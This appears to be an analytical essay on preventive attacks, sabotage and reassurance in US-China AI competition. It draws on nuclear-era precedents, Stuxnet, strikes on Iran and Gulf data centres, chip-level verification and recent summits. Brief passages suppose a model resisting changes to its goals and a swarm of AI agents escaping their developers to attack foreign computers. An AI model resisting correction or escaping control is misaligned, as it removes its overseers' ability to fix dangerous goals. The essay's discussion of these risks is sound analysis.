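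However, Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel when it attacked the data centres, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. The damaged sites mainly provided ordinary cloud services. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war will hit them, but not that a nuclear power would start a war by bombing another's AI project.

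Sites built for AI could be even more tempting targets. They tend to be larger than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, mostly because of the chips. The planned five-gigawatt American-Emirati campus near Abu Dhabi could therefore cost at least $250 billion, and it would be within 200 miles of Iran. One person quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. A single cheap drone probably couldn't destroy a whole campus, but it could start a fire or cut the power. According to Help Net Security, Iran has threatened to attack a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, though it had not done so by June.

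Most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, which the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says gives them a degree of protection. Experts told Axios that American sites could still be vulnerable to physical strikes or cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon has little spare computing power to replace what it might lose in a war.

A rival could also disable American chips in the Emirates without striking American soil, and might expect a milder response. If a great power ever attacked an AI project, it would likely start with an overseas site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats which assets and work to place in which countries as a strategic choice. A cautious government might therefore let companies run ordinary services abroad but keep the training of the most capable models at home.

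The country that hosts a data centre has the most to lose from an attack on it. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. A middle power may therefore make an enemy by hosting data centres in return for access to American AI.

So far the attacks have changed the Gulf's AI plans more than they have stopped them. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had tried to make investors hesitate and failed. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in October that construction was continuing on more than $100 billion of large projects. But insurance costs had risen sharply, and the Emirates was considering spreading its five-gigawatt campus across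 the country. In September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease for its share of the campus, and Emirati officials had raised the possibility of underground data centres and drone defences. A state may struggle to stop a superpower from building AI by making threats, given that Iran's missiles have so far not stopped its neighbours.

### The tests applied to sabotage and attack

| Measure | Does it help if the fear is true? | What does it cost if the fear is false? | Can the rival see that it is defensive? | Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner? |
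|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying and contingency plans | Yes, if leaders have time to use them | Little, unless the rival discovers them | No, since an attacker would do the same | A state may want to use secret access before it loses it |
| A public threat with a stated red line | Perhaps, if the rival believes it and has an acceptable alternative | Crises over ambiguous evidence | Partly, if the same limit applies to both sides | The rival may hide its work or hurry to finish |
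| Covert sabotage | For a while, if it works | Retaliation and more secrecy | No | The victim may speed up or strike back |
| A strike on data centres | Only if it destroys enough of them | Possibly a nuclear war that nobody needed | No | Both sides have reason to strike early |

A government can justify watching a rival's projects closely and planning its possible responses in advance, since leaders who have never considered the problem may choose badly in a crisis. The plans should include reasons not to attack and ways to check whether a frightening report is true.

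A public threat is much harder to justify by itself. It might help enforce a limit that both countries had accepted, if inspectors could show that one of them had broken it and the limit still let both develop AI more slowly. Without those conditions, the threatening state would be promising to risk war over something it can't define or reliably detect.

Covert sabotage can stay below the level of war, which may make it seem like a reasonable compromise, but it could damage systems that hospitals and businesses use. A government that found foreign code in its training computers might also reasonably fear that its military networks would be attacked next. Before approving sabotage, officials would need good evidence that a specific project was close to a dangerous ability, and some reason to think that a few months' delay would change the outcome.

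A strike on a nuclear power's data centres fails all the tests except in an extreme case. The attacker would have to be nearly certain that the rival was about to gain power nobody could resist, that the strike would stop it, and that the war would stay limited. In the earlier worked example, doubling the harm of a war to state A raised the certainty it needed before attacking from 64% to 92%. A war with a nuclear power could do far more harm than that, and no intelligence agency can currently be close to 92% certain of what is happening inside a rival's AI laboratory.

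## What past preventive attacks and decisions not to attack show

No government has openly attacked another country's AI project to stop it becoming too powerful, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes and decided against it. Israel and the United States later bombed or sabotaged the programmes of weaker countries.

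### Why the United States left the Soviet Union alone

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study led by Karl Mueller, describes the debate over whether to attack the Soviet Union first. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested attacking Soviet research sites if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. In 1948 staff and students at the Air War College concluded that only military action before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons seemed to offer lasting security.

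The idea of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union survived the first Soviet test in 1949, partly because the United States was still far ahead. The Soviet Union had about 50 bombs in 1952, and the United States had about 1,000 by the summer of 1953. In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for an atomic attack that would make the United States "the first aggressor for peace". President Truman rebuked him. The Air Force removed a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the five Soviet atomic sites in a week.

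President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. In September 1953 he wrote that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship, and that its leaders might then have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The following May a military study group told him that the United States should consider deliberately provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. But in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war, though he remained willing to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

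The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread in the American government, while RAND describes the advocates of such a war as a small minority. Both accounts fit the evidence, since few officials called for war in public but a president raised the question several times in private.

Many Americans thought a preventive war would be wrong. Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war, wrote that Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the ideal of never striking first was so powerful that even supporters of preventive war often spoke of it cryptically. An attack might also have failed. According to the historian David Holloway, a military committee found in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could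 meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In July 1950 American officials asked British officials about attacking the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War, and got no support.

The Soviet Union later built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and in 1962 it and the United States came close to war over Cuba. But the great war that supporters of an attack had expected never came, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. This shows that well-informed officials can be wrong when they think a rival's new weapon makes war inevitable, though it doesn't prove that waiting was safe, because luck played a part.

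### China's first bomb

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb much as others had feared a Soviet one. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that he and his advisers actively explored ways to stop it. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. In September Kennedy asked the son of Taiwan's leader whether 300 to 500 commandos could reach a nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. The American military then drew up a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites, but the plan required so many flights that the generals suggested looking into a nuclear attack.

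Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first to analyse both the threat and the attack carefully. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he found that an attack would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But it would delay a Chinese bomb by only about four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not have found every important site.

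His last worry was justified. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and believed that Baotou had a reactor to produce it. China was building its plutonium reactor hundreds of miles away at Jiuquan, and its first bomb used uranium. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson had called incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, had produced its first uranium suitable for a bomb three months before he finished the study.

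In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack on China. He wanted to avoid war and was campaigning as the candidate of peace. The Soviet ambassador turned down another American approach ten days later, and on 16 October China tested its bomb.

China promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first, and it was less aggressive than Kennedy had feared. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Restraint still had harmful consequences. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan built a bomb with Chinese help, though it is doubtful that delaying China by four or five years would have prevented this.

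### Two Israeli raids on reactors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed.

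Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed conclusion about the Osirak raid than supporters of preventive attack, who often cite it as a success because Iraq never got a bomb. The raid forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, but it also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam gave Iraq's main nuclear centre ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. The programme was very inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons a decade after the raid. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

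The reactor may have been less dangerous than Begin thought. It was poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if inspectors had caught it trying. But international inspectors later missed much of Iraq's secret programme, so Israel had some reason not to rely on them. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor.

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 seems to have been more successful. It destroyed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, and no public evidence shows that it built another before civil war broke out in 2011. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request to bomb the site because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. But few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria didn't retaliate.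 Israel didn't officially admit the attack until 2018, which let Syria's leader, Bashar al-Assad, avoid public humiliation. Syria also depended heavily on foreign help, while Iraq had oil money and many trained scientists to restart its program.

### Sabotage at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. It changed how fast the centrifuges spun while showing operators normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially accepted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges during this period.

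Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the Stuxnet worm had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's enrichment improved while the worm was supposedly crippling it. The number of broken machines is a poor measure of delay if the plant has spares and its operators are still learning to run it well.

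Supporters of covert sabotage can cite Stuxnet as a precedent because it did not start a war. But security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and Iran could then remove it and protect its systems better. Iran also expanded its own hacking forces, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on dozens of financial companies.

### The strikes on Iran from June 2025

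Israel began openly attacking Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, bombing its sites and killing leading scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants.

An early assessment by US military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding a large plant could take years, but Iran might need only a small hidden one to enrich the uranium it already had.

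Before the attack, the IAEA could estimate how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. Afterwards, IAEA inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States had destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but they could no longer be sure how much of the programme was left.

The effect on Iran's intentions is harder to judge. In March 2025, US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Four days after the Israeli campaign began, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the campaign might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. In the following months, Iranian officials continued to deny wanting a bomb, while some members of parliament pushed to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither is strong evidence of a decision about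 whether to build one. The strikes also did not bring lasting peace. By 1 March 2026, about eight months after the ceasefire, Iran was again at war with Israel and the United States.

Other governments also draw conclusions from such attacks. RAND suggested in 2006 that the invasion of Iraq might have helped persuade Libya to give up its nuclear programme, but that stronger states could decide they needed nuclear weapons to avoid being invaded too. The second conclusion became more persuasive in 2011, when Western air power helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up the programme.

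### When states attack, and why success is hard to judge

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. In its statistical analysis, states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. A separate team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict.

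More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states. Individual cases seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann says that concern about the military consequences helped restrain the United States over China and North Korea. India called off an attack on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that governments considered and then abandoned. Fear of the consequences may keep leaders from carrying out an attack even if it doesn't keep them from asking for a plan.

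The record can't show how often preventive attacks would work in general, because states choose the easiest targets. Iraq and Syria each relied on one main site. Suppose ten of 100 nuclear programmes each depend on a single site, and an attack on one of these has an 80% chance of success, compared with 20% for the other 90. If states attack only those ten, about eight attacks will succeed. A leader who then expected 80% against one of the other programmes would overestimate the chance of success fourfold.

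Many countries, including Sweden, gave up their nuclear ambitions without being bombed, so a country that abandons its programme after an attack might have done so anyway. But attacks could also seem less effective than they are, because states may attack the rivals they think are most determined to get a bomb, and those rivals would be the quickest to rebuild.

### The law and ethics of attacking early

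The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force must also be proportionate to the danger.

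Israel's raid on Osirak could hardly meet this test, because Iraq had not even started the reactor. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid unanimously. A strike on a data centre would be at least as hard to defend, since training an AI model is not an armed attack. Sabotage by software would not necessarily be legal either. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by international lawyers to the law on cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force, though the lawyers disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

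In 2004 a UN panel said that states with good evidence for preventive action should present that evidence to the Security Council. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, so the Council could never authorise an attack on either country's AI projects.

The main moral objection is that preventive war kills people because of something their government has not done and may never do. According to History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War*, preventive war also depends on a certainty about the future that nobody has. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy said an American attack on the missile bases would be "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

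Some defenders of preventive force reply that imminence matters only because it usually shows that force is necessary. If the danger is terrible and the last chance to stop it comes early, a state that waits until an attack is imminent may act too late. An intelligence explosion could fit this description better than any nuclear programme, because the losing side might have no way to resist afterwards. The strategist Colin Gray defends preventive war in limited circumstances.

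The reply is a good argument against banning preventive force in every imaginable case. But a leader who relies on it has to believe that the rival will gain the feared power, that it will use that power to do terrible harm, that an attack will prevent the harm, and that no milder step would. A leader who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of all four. Groves and the Air War College also believed they had to act before it was too late. If Truman had agreed with them, the United States might have killed millions of people to prevent a war that never happened.

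### Which lessons apply to AI

| | Iraq in 1981 | Iran in June 2025 | The United States or China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | None | Hundreds or thousands |
| Main targets | One reactor | Three main sites | Many commercial data centres, some of them abroad |
| What an attack would leave | Scientists and money | Scientists and perhaps most of the enriched uranium | Researchers, known methods and copies of models |

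The American decisions about the Soviet Union and China are better guides than the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, because the leading AI states have nuclear weapons and many data centres. In both decisions, American leaders weighed an uncertain gain against the risk of a much larger war. That risk is greater now, since China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes only one strike on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear sites, Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona plant. Iraq was already under heavy attack from an American-led coalition, and its missiles missed.

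There is still reason to worry despite nuclear deterrence. American leaders could see all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's risk factors in China, which fought the United States in Korea, has an autocratic government and often opposes American foreign policy.

AI's few chokepoints are mostly in the chip supply chain. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a similar chokepoint, a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the plant's remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians, two years after the German army had given up on a bomb. The AI equivalents, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's in the Netherlands, are also in third countries, and American developers depend on them more than Chinese developers do.

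Stuxnet is more relevant to covert sabotage, but Natanz was an unusually convenient target. It had thousands of nearly identical centrifuges, so the attackers could test the worm on copies before using it. AI developers change their training software often and save copies of their models as they go. A saboteur might have to find a new way in several times, risking discovery each time.

A short delay could be worth more in AI than it was against China in 1964. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too little to gain from an attack because China was likely to keep trying. A government that expected superintelligence within two years might value even one more year to make AI safer or negotiate. But an attack would make negotiation much harder, and the victim might recover quickly with its surviving models and methods.

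Iraq's response to the attack on Osirak may be the most important warning. China does not seem to have a national project to build superintelligence, but an American attack could convince Beijing that superintelligence is worth fighting over and lead it to start one in secret. Chinese companies might also stop releasing their models, which would make it harder for the United States to judge China's progress, just as the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium.

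## Reassuring the rival while hedging

If an attack can prompt a rival to start the project the attacker feared, an alarming precaution might do so too. A government can reduce that danger by giving its rival reasons to believe that the hedge is only a precaution. This is fairly easy when the hedge is a reserve of gallium, but much harder when it is an AI programme that might end in superintelligence, because the rival then has to trust how the government will use power that the government doesn't yet have.

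### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI made it easy to do so. Their idea of restraint concerns only what the United States would do after winning the AI race, so it doesn't require the country to slow down or give up its lead. Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack AI projects would protect the projects, but not a country that had already lost the race.

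Such a promise is hard to believe, partly because, as Delaney pointed out, nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage for breaking it. A later government may also have different intentions. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, under a different president, Russia seized Crimea.

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating China and lose 10 in reputation from breaking a public promise. It would break the promise, for a net gain of 90. It would keep the promise only if the loss of reputation were at least 100. A restrained government would keep its word anyway, but Beijing can't tell which kind it faces.

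States often show they are sincere by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest argue that this fails here because an aggressive state would give up at least as much as a restrained one to avoid an early war, since it expects to gain more by surviving until it has superintelligence. They therefore look for measures that would change what the United States could gain by attacking, or whether it could attack at all.

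| Way of showing restraint | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price of breaking a promise | A law making the president consult Congress before a first strike | Domination may be worth more than any political price |
| Pay a fixed cost, now or over time | Research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Leave something valuable at risk | American chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | A state with superintelligence might take them back or not need them |
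| Remove the ability to attack | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Nobody knows how to make them impossible to fool or replace |

Keeping chips abroad is the most practical of the stronger measures, because American companies could still use them remotely. But it would give the host country leverage over the United States, which Washington would accept only if it were very afraid of war.

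Developers could also train their models to refuse to help attack other countries. Today's training methods don't reliably produce such refusals, and anyone with the model weights can remove them cheaply. The refusals would also have to survive as each model helped build the next. A model that resisted changes to its goals might reassure Beijing, but engineers need to be able to change a model's goals if those goals prove dangerous.

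### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest accept that these measures might not satisfy a rival who was certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But Chinese leaders could doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one against them. They might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would have to last only until they did.

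In the earlier worked example, state A attacked only if it was at least 64% sure that it would otherwise decline. Suppose A's leaders see a 90% chance that B will gain a decisive lead, and a 78% chance that B would then use it against them. The combined chance is about 70%, so A attacks. If B can lower the 78% to 65%, the combined chance falls to about 59% and A waits, even though its leaders still think B would probably use a decisive lead against them.

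If A's leaders saw only a 50% chance of a decisive lead, they would wait even without reassurance. Modest measures therefore matter most when leaders are close to deciding on war, and outsiders may not know when that is. The real threshold would also be far above 64%, because a nuclear war would do so much harm.

### Guarantees inside the chips

A rival is more likely to believe a promise it can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes putting a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a sealed case. In outline, the system would work like this:

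1. The rivals agree on a rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs.
2. The security processor monitors what its AI chip does.
3. It issues a digitally signed report on whether the chip followed the rule, without revealing the model or the data.
4. If the agreement requires it, the processor also stops the chip from breaking the rule.
5. If someone opens the case, the device disables itself.

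Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency hid one in an American encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

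Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one finished device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 doctored devices, but only 1% with ten. This check would work better against a secret training run, which needs many thousands of chips, than against the theft of a model, for which one doctored device might be enough.

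These devices could show that particular chips had followed a rule, but not that the other side had no chips without such devices. They also couldn't easily show that a permitted model wasn't helping to design weapons, since much of the research involved also has peaceful uses.

These guarantees are also far from ready. Engineers have built some of the parts, including open-source security chips, but commercial versions aren't designed to resist a hostile government. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full technology could take several more years. Manufacturers would then have to put it in new chips, while millions of older ones stayed in use, though these would soon matter less for leading training runs. A government that expects superintelligence before 2030 therefore can't count on having the guarantees in time.

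### Watching large data centres

Governments could begin inspecting data centres sooner. Each side would first declare all its sites above a certain size, then use satellite images and electricity records to look for any the other had left out.

Inspectors could then compare a site's power use with what its declared chips should need. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana needs about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so a similar site with 200,000 chips should need about 320 megawatts. If it used 600 megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether it held undeclared chips.

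The hardest step is finding out what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, and that developers keep records of each run. Inspectors could then check traces from a random sample of chips against the records. If a forbidden run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

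But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. The gap between Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates of the computing power smuggled into China is nearly three times the capacity of the Indiana site. A register of Chinese chips would start with at least that much uncertainty, unless Beijing helped trace the smuggled ones.

Checks on training could also miss the danger that frightens governments most, which is AI agents doing AI research. These agents spend much of their time running existing models, which can look like ordinary commercial use. Inspectors might confirm that a company had kept to the agreed training limit while its agents were discovering how to train much more capable models within it.

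### Why inspection worked for uranium but not for germs

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain how a technology's civilian and military uses affect arms control. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. If the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. When both conditions hold, states can't check an agreement without revealing more than they will accept, and the technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control.

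The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, but they sit in a few specialised plants. Argentina and Brazil had both built enrichment plants in secret, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Neither has built a bomb. When Brazil wanted to hide its centrifuge design from international inspectors in 2004, the two sides reached a compromise that let inspectors track the uranium going in and out without seeing the whole machines. Inspection wasn't the only reason for this success. Both countries had returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's plants before the agreement.

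Biology has both problems, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and drug companies and military laboratories have secrets to protect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing it. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits broke down within a few years in disputes over access. Separately, negotiators spent six years on inspection rules for all the convention's members. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

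For an inspector, AI looks more like biology than uranium. An inspector who checked that an army's logistics software wasn't being used to plan an invasion would also learn how the army moved its supplies. In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI version of the IAEA would fail because checking a leading model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data.

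This view may be too pessimistic about rules that apply regardless of a model's purpose. An inspector enforcing a limit on training runs doesn't have to decide whether a run is military, and a chip that reports only the run's size reveals little else. If the hardware worked, such a rule would avoid much of the dead zone, though a ban on military AI would still fall in it.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once launched long-range missiles and space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space agencies still used open launch pads, so the two became easy to tell apart. Armed forces could similarly run their AI on separate networks and distinctive hardware, or add digital watermarks that civilian systems lack.

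Leading states and companies would set these standards through what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel". Incentives such as government contracts, access to markets and public help with compliance costs would encourage companies to join. Members would find it harder to disguise military AI as civilian, which would make later limits on particular weapons easier to negotiate.

The cartel could help with drones and missiles, but it would do less about the fear that one power will gain a decisive lead. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no major power will get far ahead. A company could build superintelligence as a civilian product, and its government could then use it for war. Rivals may not believe in the distinction between civilian and military AI anyway. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played a board game,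 as a sign of American state power.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, but both had little reason to want an AI making the decision. The statement gave officials a narrow point of agreement to build on.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting had put AI into a more practical framework. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the American specialists' forum DigiChina, was more doubtful about the new channels.

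At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. More seriously, the channel had no starting date, and nobody had said which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

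An incident channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped its developers and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack wasn't an act of war and help stop it. The channel would work only if Beijing answered and believed the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

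The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary describes a new understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

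These agreements reduce the danger of accidents, but they don't address Beijing's fear that a stronger United States will use AI to dominate it. A president could order that domination while keeping every promise about human control. Mueller warns in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues that when words and actions conflict, rivals usually believe the actions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

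Mueller also advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will let it do. Trump has exaggerated the lead itself. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the United States is ahead by "at least a year" and perhaps two, well above the measured six to eight months, and that it won't be "putting on brakes". Chinese officials who believed him would have more reason to speed up their own AI development.

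### How a rival could exploit reassurance

A state can pretend to be restrained while it prepares to break its promises, or it can keep its promises and use the talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May as partly an attempt to delay new American tariffs and export controls. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing its advantage.

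A rival may also ask for more than reassurance. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement giving the Chinese account of the September summit, quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Washington could promise to respect China's sovereignty and still keep its lead in AI, but it might have to give up much of that lead if it accepted Wang's principle as a rule for AI.

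How much a state can safely concede depends on how quickly it would discover cheating. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to stop developing stronger models, but China secretly continues. The United States would still be three months ahead if inspectors discovered this after four months, but two months behind if they took nine. A government should therefore hedge first whenever it would discover a broken promise too late to recover. Backup systems, new encryption and secure nuclear forces give it more time to recover, which makes it safer to accept limits later.

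A government needn't delay reassurances that leave it no weaker, such as publishing the size of a reserve or explaining the purpose of a programme.

| Hedge | What its owner could add | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A chip reserve | A published limit, well below what a leading training run needs | Purchases, buildings and power use |
| AI that finds software flaws | Free repairs for software that both countries use | The repairs themselves |
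| Export controls | A clear condition for lifting them | Whether the controls end once it meets the condition |
| A protected training centre | Limits on training runs, settled before construction | Power use now, and perhaps chip reports later |
| Plans for sabotage | Very little beyond a promise not to strike first | Almost nothing |

The owner of a planned protected training centre should reassure the rival before building it, because once construction is under way the owner has already spent the money and may find it hard to stop. If the two sides can't agree on limits beforehand, the owner can put off building the deep bunker and rely on ordinary security.
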